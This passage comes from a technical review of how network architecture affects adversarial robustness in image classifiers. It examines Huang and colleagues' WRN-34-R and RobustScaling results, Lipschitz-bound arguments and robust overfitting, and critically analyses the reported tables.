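Huang and colleagues next multiplied all three widening factors of w10-10-4 by a common ratio $\gamma$. A ratio of 0.5, for instance, gives w5-5-2.

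| γ | Parameters | FLOPs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.07M | 0.3G | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 0.5 | 4.27M | 1.2G | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 1.0 | 17.05M | 4.8G | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 1.5 | 38.33M | 10.8G | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 2.0 | 68.12M | 19.1G | 88.12% | 55.35% |

Raising $\gamma$ from 0.25 to 0.5 quadrupled the network's size and added 3.2 points to accuracy under PGD-20. Raising it from 1.0 to 2.0 quadrupled the size again but added less than 0.4 points, which is smaller than the difference between the two scores for w10-10-4. Clean accuracy kept rising with size, gaining 1.1 points between 1.0 and 2.0.

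The network with $\gamma = 0.5$ scored about two points higher under PGD-20 than WRN-34-10, with less than a tenth of the parameters and under a fifth of the compute, but its clean accuracy was nearly three points lower. Huang and colleagues did not report uniform networks of this size, so it is unclear how much of its robustness comes from its shape. Wu and colleagues had found that standard adversarial training regularises wide networks too weakly, and this problem may be milder in a small uniform network. WRN-34-3, which has about 4.2 million parameters, would have been a suitable comparison.

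The two tables together also suggest that performance depends on the size of the last stage relative to the others. The last stage has 512 channels in both w10-10-8 and w20-20-8, but doubling the width of the earlier stages went with a rise in score from 52.62% to 55.35%. The change also more than tripled the compute, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of proportion from that of overall size.

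### WRN-34-R under PGD-20 and AutoAttack

The network with $\gamma = 2.0$ is WRN-34-R, which Huang and colleagues compared with WRN-34-12. The two have similar parameter counts, but WRN-34-R needs about twice the compute. A later study, led by a different Huang, compares networks at fixed FLOP counts instead.

The 2021 study used four training methods for the main comparison. The fourth, robust self-training (RST), adds 500,000 extra images to the CIFAR-10 training set. The table gives robust accuracy at the best checkpoint, with WRN-34-12 first and WRN-34-R second in each pair.

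| Dataset | Training | PGD-20 | Gain | AutoAttack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SAT | 53.09% → 55.35% | 2.26 | 49.18% → 50.03% | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 56.01% → 57.66% | 1.65 | 51.83% → 53.46% | 1.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 57.95% → 59.13% | 1.18 | 51.21% → 52.48% | 1.27 |
| CIFAR-10 + 500K images | RST | 65.56% → 66.51% | 0.95 | 60.96% → 61.56% | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | SAT | 27.61% → 29.02% | 1.41 | 24.42% → 25.20% | 0.78 |
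| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 29.48% → 29.92% | 0.44 | 24.85% → 25.23% | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 32.43% → 34.12% | 1.69 | 26.92% → 28.63% | 1.71 |

WRN-34-R was ahead in all seven settings under both attacks. Several of the gains are small enough to be chance differences between two training runs, but chance alone is unlikely to put the same network ahead every time. The lead could still come from the extra compute as much as from the division of capacity among stages.

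With TRADES and MART, the gain under AutoAttack was about as large as the gain under PGD-20. With standard adversarial training, the gain was much smaller under AutoAttack, falling from 2.26 points to 0.85 on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues used standard adversarial training for all the networks in the depth and width experiments, and tested them only with PGD-20. If the 2.2-point gain of w10-10-4 shrank in the same proportion, it would be about 0.8 points under AutoAttack. The paper has no AutoAttack score for w10-10-4 at its original size or for any network in the depth grid.

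Huang and colleagues selected the best checkpoint by its PGD-20 accuracy and described no separate validation set, so they apparently chose it on the test images, a practice Rice and colleagues had criticised. This would bias the reported accuracy slightly upward. The grid scores probably have the same bias, since the 55.35% in the scaling table is also the best-checkpoint score of WRN-34-R under standard adversarial training.

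WRN-34-R also led at the last checkpoint, where the scores do not depend on checkpoint selection. Its advantage on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was 0.69 points with standard adversarial training, 2.42 with TRADES and 2.22 with MART. Between the best checkpoint and the last, it lost about 2.6 points with TRADES and MART, while WRN-34-12 lost about 3.4. Both lost a little over three points with standard adversarial training. WRN-34-R was thus less prone to robust overfitting with TRADES and MART, but did not avoid it.

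The ranking on CIFAR-100 was different under one attack, a version of Carlini–Wagner that targets the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. WRN-34-R scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower than WRN-34-12 under this attack at the best checkpoint with all three training methods. Huang and colleagues replied that this version is weaker than the original and that AutoAttack is more reliable. The scores support this. With standard adversarial training, WRN-34-12 had 42.02% accuracy under this attack but only 24.42% under AutoAttack, so the attack missed many adversarial examples that AutoAttack found.

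They also tested the two wide networks against black-box attacks, in which the attacker has no access to the network under test. They created the adversarial examples on an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. With standard adversarial training, accuracy under transferred PGD-20 examples was 85.15% for WRN-34-12 and 86.10% for WRN-34-R. Clean accuracy was 87.09% and 88.04%, so each network lost 1.94 points, and the advantage of WRN-34-R under this attack came entirely from its higher clean accuracy. With TRADES and MART, both networks also lost about two points.

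### The place of architecture among other improvements

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public leaderboard of AutoAttack results, lists the WRN-34-R trained with extra images at 61.56%, and at 62.54% when Huang and colleagues kept a running average of its weights during training. Averaging added about one point without changing the architecture, more than the 0.60 points by which the reshaped network had beaten WRN-34-12.

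The leaderboard also lists a uniform WRN-28-10 at 62.76%, which Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained in 2020 with extra data, weight averaging and a different activation function. It has about half as many parameters as WRN-34-R and needs just over a quarter of the compute. Huang and colleagues compared their result with a larger network from the same group, WRN-70-16 at 65.88%, and did not list the smaller one. WRN-34-R improved on a uniform network trained with the same recipe, but a better recipe could outweigh that improvement even in a much smaller uniform network.

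### Other architectures and ImageNet

Huang and colleagues tested whether the result held beyond wide residual networks by cutting the last stage of three other networks to 40% of its original width. The first was VGG-11, a convolutional network without shortcut connections. The second was DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. The third came from DARTS, an automated architecture search.

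Unlike WRN-34-R, the narrowed versions of these networks were not scaled up afterwards, so they are smaller than the originals. They provide the paper's only AutoAttack results for narrowing the last stage alone. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of the original and narrowed networks at the best checkpoint of standard adversarial training. GAMA is a 100-step attack based on the margin between classes.

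| Network | Parameters | PGD-20 | GAMA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 9.23M → 5.83M | 45.46% → 45.97% | 40.65% → 41.31% | 39.84% → 40.65% |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.96M → 6.00M | 54.79% → 55.16% | 51.00% → 51.44% | 50.34% → 50.54% |
| DARTS | 6.58M → 2.53M | 54.23% → 55.01% | 50.74% → 50.94% | 49.98% → 50.54% |

Some of the figures for DenseNet-121 and DARTS are probably wrong. The two narrowed networks have identical AutoAttack scores, 47.75% at the last checkpoint and 50.54% at the best. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the two original networks also have identical scores, as do the two narrowed ones. Two unrelated architectures are very unlikely to agree to two decimal places this often, so someone probably copied numbers from one row to another. The repeated figures appear in both the preprint by Huang and colleagues and the version published at NeurIPS. Nothing in the paper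 indicates which rows are correct.

The GAMA scores are not duplicated, so they are a safer basis for comparing the two architectures. They rose by 0.44 points for DenseNet-121 and 0.20 for DARTS. VGG-11, which has no duplicated figures, gained 0.81 points under AutoAttack. Each gain is similar to or smaller than the differences between repeated runs of the wide networks. The evidence that a narrower last stage does no harm in these architectures is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves robustness. Narrowing still reduced the number of parameters in the DARTS network by 62%.

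On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues tested one pair of networks. They cut the width of ResNet-50's last stage to 40%, then widened the whole network until it had as many parameters as before. To limit computation, they trained both versions with FastAT, a faster form of adversarial training, at a perturbation bound of 4/255. Clean accuracy rose from 55.45% to 56.63%, and accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack rose from 30.48% to 31.14%. They reported no AutoAttack result for this pair. Restoring the parameter count by widening the earlier stages also increases compute, so the 0.66-point gain under PGD is ambiguous in the same way as the comparison between WRN-34-R and WRN-34-12.

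## Why a smaller last stage might help: the Lipschitz account and its limits

Huang and colleagues explained their results by how steeply a network's output can change with its input. The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. Suppose that no allowed perturbation can move any class score by more than $L\epsilon$. The score of the correct class then falls by at most $L\epsilon$, and the score of a rival class rises by at most $L\epsilon$. The prediction cannot change if $2L\epsilon$ is smaller than the margin, which is the gap between the two highest scores. Abuduweili and Liu (2024), in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, use this condition to link the constant to robustness. It depends on the ratio of the margin to the constant.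 Multiplying all scores by ten makes both ten times larger and leaves every prediction as it was, so a small constant alone does not make a network robust.

### Deriving the bound

Computing $L$ exactly is impractical for a large network, so Huang and colleagues derived an upper bound. Like the bound in the RACL search, it multiplies the constants of successive parts of the network, in this case single layers. For a layer with weight matrix $\theta_j$, the constant is the spectral norm $\|\theta_j\|_2$, or largest stretch. ReLU never enlarges a change, so a network with $n$ layers satisfies

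$$L(f) \le \prod_{j=1}^{n} \|\theta_j\|_2$$

The next step replaces each norm with its expected value for random weights. If an $N \times M$ matrix has independent entries from a standard normal distribution, its expected spectral norm is at most $\sqrt{N} + \sqrt{M}$. Weights with standard deviation $\sigma_j$ multiply this by $\sigma_j$. With $h_j$ units in layer $j$, the bound on the expected constant becomes

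$$\prod_{j=1}^{n} \big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}} + \sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j$$

For example, a network with 16 inputs, three hidden layers of 64 units, 16 outputs and $\sigma = 0.1$ throughout has factors of 1.2, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.2, so the bound is their product, 3.69. Cutting the last hidden layer to 16 units changes the factors to 1.2, 1.6, 1.2 and 0.8, which halves the bound to 1.84. Cutting the first hidden layer instead gives the same four factors in reverse order, and so the same bound.

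For a convolution with a $k_j \times k_j$ filter, $W_{j-1}$ input channels on an $m_j \times m_j$ grid and $W_j$ output channels, the corresponding factor is

$$\big(m_j\sqrt{W_{j-1}} + (m_j - k_j + 1)\sqrt{W_j}\big)\,\sigma_j$$

Huang and colleagues derived their factor by writing the convolution as one large matrix and applying the result for Gaussian matrices. That result requires independent entries, but the entries of this matrix are not independent, because it repeats the same filter weights at every image position and is zero elsewhere. For a convolution that wraps around the image edges, a Fourier transform splits the matrix into one small matrix per frequency. The expected norm is then roughly $k_j(\sqrt{W_{j-1}} + \sqrt{W_j})\,\sigma_j$, which barely depends on the grid size. The published factor is larger than this for the grids in a wide residual network, so it probably still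 holds as an upper bound, but it exaggerates the steepness of the early stages most.

The theorem also omits batch normalization, which rescales every channel and can cancel or amplify the effect of larger weights.

### What the bound implies for each stage

Multiplying both the input and the output channels of a layer by $c$ multiplies its factor by $\sqrt{c}$, whichever stage the layer is in. Narrowing any stage of WRN-34-10 from a widening factor of 10 to 4 does this to nine of its ten 3×3 convolutions. Each of the nine factors shrinks to 63%, and their product falls to about 1/60. Narrowing the first or second stage also reduces the input channels of the next stage, which lowers the bound further. In the experiments, only narrowing the last stage helped, although narrowing an early stage should have helped at least as much if a lower bound meant more robustness.

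This calculation assumes that $\sigma_j$ stays the same when the width changes, but networks usually start training with smaller weights in wider layers. He initialization, a common choice with ReLU, sets $\sigma_j = \sqrt{2/h_{j-1}}$. Each factor then becomes $\sqrt{2}\,\big(1 + \sqrt{h_j/h_{j-1}}\big)$, which depends only on the ratio of neighbouring widths. Narrowing a stage lowers the factor where that stage begins and raises the factor where the next one begins. The last stage is an exception because only the ten-class classifier follows it.

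For a plain chain of layers with the widths of WRN-34-10, cutting the last stage to 40% of its width lowers this version of the bound by 16%. Cutting the first stage by the same proportion lowers the bound by 3%, and cutting the second raises it by 5%. These small differences agree with the direction of the experimental results, but they apply to a network before training.

Huang and colleagues assumed that trained weights still follow a Gaussian distribution. As a check, they plotted the weights of one convolution in each of blocks 1, 5 and 10 of an adversarially trained WRN-34-10. None of these blocks is in the last stage. Such a plot also can't show whether the weights are independent, and training makes them depend on one another.

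### The measured slopes

Huang and colleagues also measured an empirical Lipschitz constant, for which they used PGD-20 to find a perturbed copy $x'_i$ of each of $n$ test images:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x'_i} \frac{\|f_\theta(x_i) - f_\theta(x'_i)\|_1}{\|x_i - x'_i\|_\infty}$$

The numerator is the sum of the changes in all output values, and the denominator is the largest change in any colour value. For the whole network, $f_\theta$ gives the ten class scores; for a single block, it is replaced by that block's output. PGD searches for a high loss rather than the steepest slope, so the measurement probably underestimates the true maximum.

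Within each stage, the constant rose from block to block, and it fell at the transition to the next stage. Part of this fall comes from the definition, because the numerator is a sum over the block's output values. A block of WRN-34-10 has 163,840 output values in the first stage, 81,920 in the second and 40,960 in the third, so the sum tends to halve at each transition even if the average change per value stays the same. Narrowing a stage lowers the constants of its blocks for the same reason. The constant for the whole network avoids this problem because every network has ten scores, but it still depends on the scale of those scores.

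Making the last stage shallower or narrower lowered the Lipschitz constant of the whole network and raised perturbation stability. The effect was clearer for width. Narrowing the first stage lowered the constants of its own blocks but not that of the whole network. Narrowing the second stage lowered both, but clean accuracy, stability and robust accuracy did not improve.

The second-stage result is the strongest evidence against the simple Lipschitz account. Losing capacity can lower a network's clean accuracy, and with it robust accuracy, even if the network becomes smoother. But perturbation stability does not require correct predictions, so a smoother network should have scored higher on it. It did not, possibly because the margins shrank along with the Lipschitz constant. Huang and colleagues did not report margins.

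They acknowledged that their theory covers only how adjacent layers or blocks interact. To explain why the last stage is different, they conjectured that it affects the overall Lipschitz constant more directly because it is closer to the output. In WRN-34-R, the wider first and second stages had larger constants than those of WRN-34-12, but the last stage offset this, and the overall constant was lower. This fits the idea that later layers can dampen changes from earlier ones, while few layers remain to dampen changes from the last stage. The conjecture does not explain why narrowing the second stage did not help even though it lowered the overall constant.

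Their scaling experiment also shows that a network can become smoother without becoming more robust. Scaling w10-10-4 down to a quarter of its width gave a much lower empirical Lipschitz constant and higher stability. However, their accuracy figures imply that 63.1% of the correctly classified images survived PGD-20 in the small network and 63.2% in the full-size one. The higher stability must therefore have come mainly from misclassified images, for which PGD probably overstates it. Narrowing only the last stage of WRN-34-10, from a width factor of 10 to 4, did raise the surviving share, from 59.7% to 62.4%.

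### Whether the constant predicts robustness in other networks

Later studies suggest that slopes measured near real images are a better guide to robustness than the product of layer norms. In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) used ordinary training on fully connected and convolutional networks for MNIST and a residual network for CIFAR-10, each at ten widths. They tested the networks with PGD and AutoAttack. Wider networks were more robust, but their product of layer norms was not meaningfully smaller.

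Gupta and colleagues also estimated a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant by finding the steepest slope of the difference between any two class scores at test images and at 100 randomly perturbed copies of each image. In the residual and fully connected families, networks with higher robust accuracy had lower estimates, but they did not claim this for the convolutional family. All these networks kept the same depth and general design as they grew, so the results do not show that the constant can rank networks with different stage layouts.

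Abuduweili and Liu compared depths as well as widths, using fully connected networks trained on MNIST without adversarial training. They reported certified accuracy. An image counts toward it if the network classifies the image correctly and a verification method proves that no perturbation of Euclidean length up to 1 changes the class. The last two rows show the results with strong weight decay, which penalizes large weights, or with smaller initial weights.

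| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, width 128 | 94.2% | 86.4% | 76.0 |
| 2 layers, width 512 | 94.4% | 87.1% | 68.9 |
| 4 layers, width 128 | 96.5% | 58.2% | 102.5 |
| 4 layers, width 512 | 97.1% | 59.3% | 94.5 |
| 4 layers, width 128, strong weight decay | 94.0% | 84.1% | 40.1 |
| 4 layers, width 128, smaller initial weights | 92.8% | 72.0% | 99.7 |

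(They do not state the size of the network in the weight-decay test. Its result without weight decay is almost identical to that of the four-layer network of width 128.)

At a fixed depth, certified accuracy fell as the constant rose, as the theory predicts. Across depths, the constant was less informative about certified accuracy. The four-layer network with strong weight decay had about half the constant of the narrow two-layer network but slightly lower certified accuracy. Smaller initial weights changed the constant by less than 3% but raised certified accuracy by almost 14 points. The verification method is interval bound propagation, which carries a range of possible values through the network. These ranges grow looser with each layer, so some of the drop in certified accuracy with depth may come from the method rather than the networks.

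Limiting the Lipschitz constant directly can still make a network more robust. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two fully connected networks with about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. The first lost accuracy more slowly as the attack grew stronger. The networks also differed in optimizer and weight constraint, so the comparison is better evidence for controlling the constant during training than for using it to choose an architecture.

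### Other theories of width and depth

Theoretical results conflict on whether width makes a network less robust. Like Huang and colleagues in their 2021 bound, Abuduweili and Liu used the largest stretch of a random matrix, but they applied it to the derivative of the whole network instead of to each layer. They tied the variance of the weights to the layer widths, as Xavier initialization does. Under these assumptions, the expected Lipschitz constant falls roughly with the square root of the hidden width. Their formula closely matched numerical measurements on untrained networks. The two results conflict largely because the analyses hold different quantities fixed as a layer widens.

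Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, objected that the Lipschitz constant describes only the worst case. They instead took the average size of the output change when a perturbation is drawn at random from a small ball around the input. They called this quantity perturbation stability too, although here a larger value means a less stable network. For a fully connected network with $L$ layers, hidden width $m$, $d$ inputs and $o$ outputs, their bound under He initialization is of order

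$$\sqrt{\frac{L^3 m}{d}}\;e^{-m/L^3} + \sqrt{\frac{o}{d}}$$

The square root grows with width and the exponential shrinks, so the bound rises, then falls, then levels off. It peaks at $m = L^3/2$, which is 500 units for ten layers and almost 20,000 for 34 layers. By this formula, a 34-layer network with a few hundred units per layer would be in the range where more width does harm. But the formula ignores constant factors and convolutions, so it can't establish whether this is true of WRN-34-10. Zhu and colleagues found the predicted rise and fall in experiments on MNIST with two to ten layers and widths from 16 to 16,384.

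Greater depth increased the output change under He initialization but reduced it under LeCun initialization, which gives the initial weights half the variance. These results assume lazy training, in which the weights barely move from their initial values. For networks whose weights move far, Zhu and colleagues proved a bound only for two-layer networks early in training, where greater width helped.

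They also translated the 2021 bound into their own measure and, for an initialization similar to He's, got $2^{(3L-5)/2}\sqrt{m}$. The first factor is about $4 \times 10^{14}$ for 34 layers. A bound this loose is of little use for explaining a difference of two percentage points in robust accuracy. Their own measure has a different weakness, because it uses perturbations in random directions, while an attacker chooses the direction.

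Another argument for large networks is the conjecture, described in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025), that a network that fits its training data exactly must have a large Lipschitz constant unless it has many more parameters than training examples. The conjecture concerns the total number of parameters and gives no reason to put them in one stage instead of another.

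In *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed a theory for adversarially trained residual networks with different activations, shortcuts and filter sizes. They linked robust accuracy to a neural tangent kernel, a function describing how a training step on one image changes the output for another. Like Zhu and colleagues, they gave all hidden layers the same width. The 2021 bound at least lets each layer have its own width, which a theory of stage allocation needs.

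### Overfitting in the late stages

A different explanation is that the last stage, which has most of the parameters, memorizes the training images. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes robust overfitting to excessive memorization of the training labels. Two studies looked at where in the network this overfitting arises.

Ramkumar, Zonooz and Arani (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization*, reset half the weights in one of the four stages of an 18-layer residual network to random values during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Resetting either of the last two stages this way narrowed the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. Resetting the early stages did not, and it often lowered robust test accuracy. But the last stage has more than 50 times as many weights as the first, so resetting half of each removes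 very different amounts of learned information. The experiment shows that the late stages matter for overfitting, but it does not show that their position is the reason.

Building on this finding, Ramkumar and colleagues developed a training method that resets 5% of the late-stage weights of WRN-34-10 every five epochs. Accuracy under PGD-20 at the last checkpoint rose from 48.16% to 59.23%. The method also averages the weights over time and adds a loss that keeps the network's predictions close to those of the averaged network, so the resets alone may not account for the gain.

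*Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* (2024) reports a related test on ResNet-18. Updating only the early blocks reduced overfitting but also lowered accuracy. Updating the two middle blocks kept robust test accuracy relatively stable at a higher level. These results are consistent with late layers contributing to overfitting, but the test left layers' weights unchanged rather than making the layers smaller.

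The 2021 study allows a more direct check. The table shows how many percentage points of robust accuracy each network lost between its best and last checkpoints under standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The reshaped versions of the first three networks have a narrower last stage and are smaller overall. The fourth row compares WRN-34-12 with WRN-34-R, which has about the same number of parameters.

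| Network | PGD-20: original | PGD-20: reshaped | GAMA: original | GAMA: reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 2.84 | 2.04 | 2.06 | 1.60 |
| DenseNet-121 | 3.12 | 2.64 | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| DARTS | 4.79 | 2.65 | 4.22 | 2.23 |
| WRN-34-12 / WRN-34-R | 3.17 | 4.27 | 2.95 | 2.91 |

All three smaller networks overfitted less. Under GAMA, the narrowed DARTS network led the original by 0.20 points at the best checkpoint and 2.19 at the last, so nearly all of its final advantage came from reduced overfitting. With this training method, WRN-34-R did not overfit less than WRN-34-12, even though its last stage has about half as many parameters. The other three may therefore have overfitted less because of their smaller total size. With TRADES and MART, WRN-34-R did overfit less than WRN-34-12, so the training loss matters too.

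Reduced overfitting cannot be the whole explanation, because the reshaped networks also led at their best checkpoints. Rice and colleagues tested several regularization and data augmentation methods and found that none, used alone, improved significantly on early stopping. If a smaller last stage only prevented late overfitting, early stopping should have removed most of its advantage. Early stopping did remove most of the advantage for DARTS, but WRN-34-R kept its lead over WRN-34-12.

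### Capacity in the early stages

The gain might instead come from placing more of the network's capacity at high resolution, as Huang and colleagues conjectured from their depth grid. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) provide some indirect support in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*. They retrained different parts of VGG and residual networks on ordinary or adversarial images and traced the vulnerability to the early layers, which extract simple features. Retraining only the later layers did not make a network robust. This shows that the early layers must learn robust features, but not that they need more channels or blocks to do so.

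The depth grid fits this explanation, since d7-7-1 and d5-5-1 both beat networks with the same compute but fewer blocks in the first two stages. The width experiment fits it less well. The first two stages of w10-10-4 are identical to those of WRN-34-10, and their share of the total compute rises from 66% to 92% only because the last stage shrinks. Extra early capacity therefore cannot explain why w10-10-4 was more robust. The cause must involve the last stage, perhaps through smoother outputs, less overfitting or an effect on how the earlier stages train. WRN-34-R has both wider early stages and a narrower last stage than WRN-34-12, so either change could explain its lead.

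## 2022: ratios of depth and width under a compute budget

WRN-34-R had beaten a uniform network of similar size while using twice the compute, so its lead could have come from the extra compute alone. Shihua Huang and colleagues, a different group from the 2021 study's, compared it with two uniform networks, one with the same number of parameters and one with the same compute. They released their work in December 2022 and published it at the CVPR conference in 2023. They also trained a much larger grid of networks, from which they derived RobustScaling, a rule that sets the depth and width of every stage for a given number of FLOPs.

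Their baseline recipe was 100 epochs of TRADES with the usual weighting of 6. They repeated experiments with different random seeds and reported averages. They used CW40, a 40-step Carlini–Wagner attack, for most comparisons of architectures, and ran AutoAttack on a smaller set of networks.

### WRN-34-R at equal parameters and at equal compute

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

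| Network | Parameters | FLOPs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5M | 9.6G | 51.97% ± 0.09 | 25.47% ± 0.10 |
| WRN-46-14 | 128M | 18.6G | 52.63% ± 0.18 | 26.28% ± 0.03 |
| WRN-34-R | 68.1M | 19.1G | 53.23% ± 0.07 | 26.31% ± 0.03 |
| WRN-70-16 | 267M | 38.8G | 52.80% ± 0.14 | 26.12% ± 0.24 |

With equal parameter counts, WRN-34-R led WRN-34-12 by 1.26 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on CIFAR-100. The 2021 study had reported leads of 1.63 and 0.38 points with the same loss, so the advantage held when another group repeated the comparison over several runs.

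At equal compute, WRN-34-R led WRN-46-14 by 0.60 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 on CIFAR-100. Matching the compute therefore removed about half of the gain on CIFAR-10 and nearly all of it on CIFAR-100. The 0.60-point lead is well outside the variation between runs, while the 0.03-point lead is effectively a tie. Under PGD-20, however, WRN-34-R led by 1.14 points on CIFAR-100.

The new figures support the 2021 claim by Hanxun Huang and colleagues that some layouts are more robust than others under the same parameter budget. They give much less support to the broader idea that a smaller last stage makes better use of a given amount of compute. On both datasets, WRN-34-R is at least as robust as WRN-46-14 with only about half the parameters.

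WRN-46-14 is an imperfect control because it has seven blocks per stage, while WRN-34-R has five. If depth helps at a fixed budget, as the group's other experiments suggest, this comparison understates the benefit of the 2021 layout. A uniform WRN-34-17 would have better isolated the effect of dividing capacity among stages, but Huang and colleagues did not train one. Calculated from its layers, that network would need about 19.2G FLOPs and have 133 million parameters.

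WRN-70-16 has twice the compute of WRN-34-R and almost four times the parameters, yet it scored lower on CIFAR-10. Uniform networks had almost stopped improving by that size. The fixed weighting may partly explain this, since Wu and colleagues had found that wide networks need a weighting well above 6.

### The depth and width grids

For the depth grid, Huang and colleagues gave each of the three stages 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 or 11 blocks and trained all 7³ = 343 combinations. For the width grid, they gave each stage a widening factor of 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 or 20 and trained all 8³ = 512 combinations. Everything else stayed at the baseline settings.

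They first tested whether bigger networks were more robust, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 if the larger network in every pair is more robust and 0 if size carries no information about robustness. It was 0.561 for depth and 0.220 for width, and they concluded that neither correlation was substantial. That is fair for width but understates the correlation for depth. Leaving ties aside, these values mean that the deeper network was more robust in about 78% of pairs and the wider network in about 61%.

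Networks with the same compute still differed considerably, so Huang and colleagues looked at how the best and worst divided their capacity. They grouped the networks by total depth or total width and ranked each group by accuracy under CW40. In the depth grid, the top networks spread most of their blocks evenly over the first two stages and had fewer in the third, while the bottom networks had most of their blocks in the third. In the width grid, the top networks had their largest widening factor in the second stage and a small one in the third, while the bottom networks had widened the third stage at the expense of the second.

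Averaging over the top-ranked networks at all levels gave two ratios:

$$D_1 : D_2 : D_3 = 2 : 2 : 1 \qquad W_1 : W_2 : W_3 = 2 : 2.5 : 1$$

In channels, the second ratio is 32 : 80 : 64, so the last stage has 20% fewer channels than the middle one. The last two stages of w10-10-4, the layout from 2021, have 320 and 256 channels, which is the same proportion. The two groups used different losses, attacks and ways of choosing a layout, so their agreement is better evidence for a narrow last stage than either grid alone. The 2022 ratio makes the first stage somewhat narrower than the 2021 layout does.

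### The balance between depth and width

The two ratios fix the shape of a network but leave open how to split a budget between more blocks and more channels. Huang and colleagues described this split by the depth share

$$r_D = \frac{\sum D_i}{\sum D_i + \sum W_i}$$

They varied $r_D$ from 0.3 to just under 0.95 at budgets of 5G and 20G FLOPs. At both budgets, robustness under CW40 rose steadily until $r_D$ reached about 0.7, then fell quickly. Standard networks have much lower values of $r_D$. WRN-28-10 has 12 blocks and widening factors that sum to 30, so its $r_D$ is 0.29. The value is 0.41 for WRN-70-16 and 0.24 for WRN-34-R, which has doubled widths.

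With the stage ratios fixed, a budget of 5G FLOPs allows about 11 blocks at a share of 0.3, with roughly 150, 380 and 300 channels in the three stages. At 0.7 it allows about 34 blocks with 86, 214 and 171 channels, and at 0.9 about 85 blocks with 55, 137 and 109. Huang and colleagues do not explain why robustness drops beyond 0.7. One plausible reason is that the stages become too narrow, since a network with 40, 80 and 64 channels also lost robustness in the 2021 scaling test.

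This sweep is the cleanest CIFAR evidence that deep, narrow networks resist attack better than shallow, wide ones. Because the ratios among the stages stay the same, networks with equal FLOPs also have nearly equal numbers of parameters, so neither FLOPs nor parameter count can explain the rise in robustness. The value 0.7, however, depends on how depth and width are counted. Its calculation adds the number of blocks to a width multiplier, which is applied to a base of 16, 32 or 64 channels, so different base channel counts would change it.

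### A worked example at 5G FLOPs

RobustScaling combines the two stage ratios with $r_D = 0.7$ and a target for FLOPs. Write the depths as $2d$, $2d$ and $d$, and the widening factors as $2w$, $2.5w$ and $w$. The depth share then requires

$$\frac{5d}{5d + 5.5w} = 0.7, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \approx 2.57\,w$$

A basic block with widening factor $W$ needs about 4.72 million × $W^2$ operations, whichever stage it is in. The whole network therefore needs approximately

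$$4.72 \times 10^6 \sum D_i W_i^2 = 4.72 \times 10^6 \times 21.5\,d w^2$$

Setting this to 5 billion gives $d w^2 \approx 49.3$. Substituting $d = 2.57\,w$ gives $w^3 \approx 19.2$, so $w \approx 2.68$ and $d \approx 6.87$. The depths come to 13.7, 13.7 and 6.9 and the widening factors to 5.4, 6.7 and 2.7. Rounding them gives 14-14-7 and 5-7-3, the published setting for this budget. Huang and colleagues call the resulting network WRN-A1. Its channel counts are 5 × 16 = 80, 7 × 32 = 224 and 3 × 64 = 192, and the exact layer sizes give these totals:

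| Stage | Blocks | Channels | Parameters | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 80 | 1.6M (8%) | 1.61G (32%) |
| 2 | 14 | 224 | 12.4M (66%) | 3.17G (62%) |
| 3 | 7 | 192 | 4.7M (25%) | 0.30G (6%) |
| Whole network | 35 | | 18.7M | 5.08G |

WRN-28-10 and WRN-A1 need about the same compute. The last stage holds 76% of the parameters and uses a third of the FLOPs in WRN-28-10, compared with 25% and 6% in WRN-A1. Most of the capacity has moved to the middle stage, not the first.

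Depth and width grow together as the budget increases. Compute is proportional to depth times width squared, so doubling both takes eight times the compute. The published settings follow this closely. From 5G to 40G, the number of blocks rises from 35 to 68 and the sum of the widening factors from 15 to 30. In the next table, the sizes of the WRN-A networks are calculated from their layers.

| Network | Blocks | Widening factors | Parameters | FLOPs | Uniform network with similar compute |
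|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-A1 | 14-14-7 | 5-7-3 | 18.7M | 5.1G | WRN-28-10: 36.5M, 5.2G |
| WRN-A2 | 17-17-8 | 7-9-4 | 38.3M | 10.8G | WRN-34-12: 66.5M, 9.6G |
| WRN-A3 | 22-22-11 | 8-11-5 | 75.2M | 20.2G | WRN-46-14: 128M, 18.6G |
| WRN-A4 | 27-28-13 | 10-14-6 | 147M | 40.4G | WRN-70-16: 267M, 38.8G |

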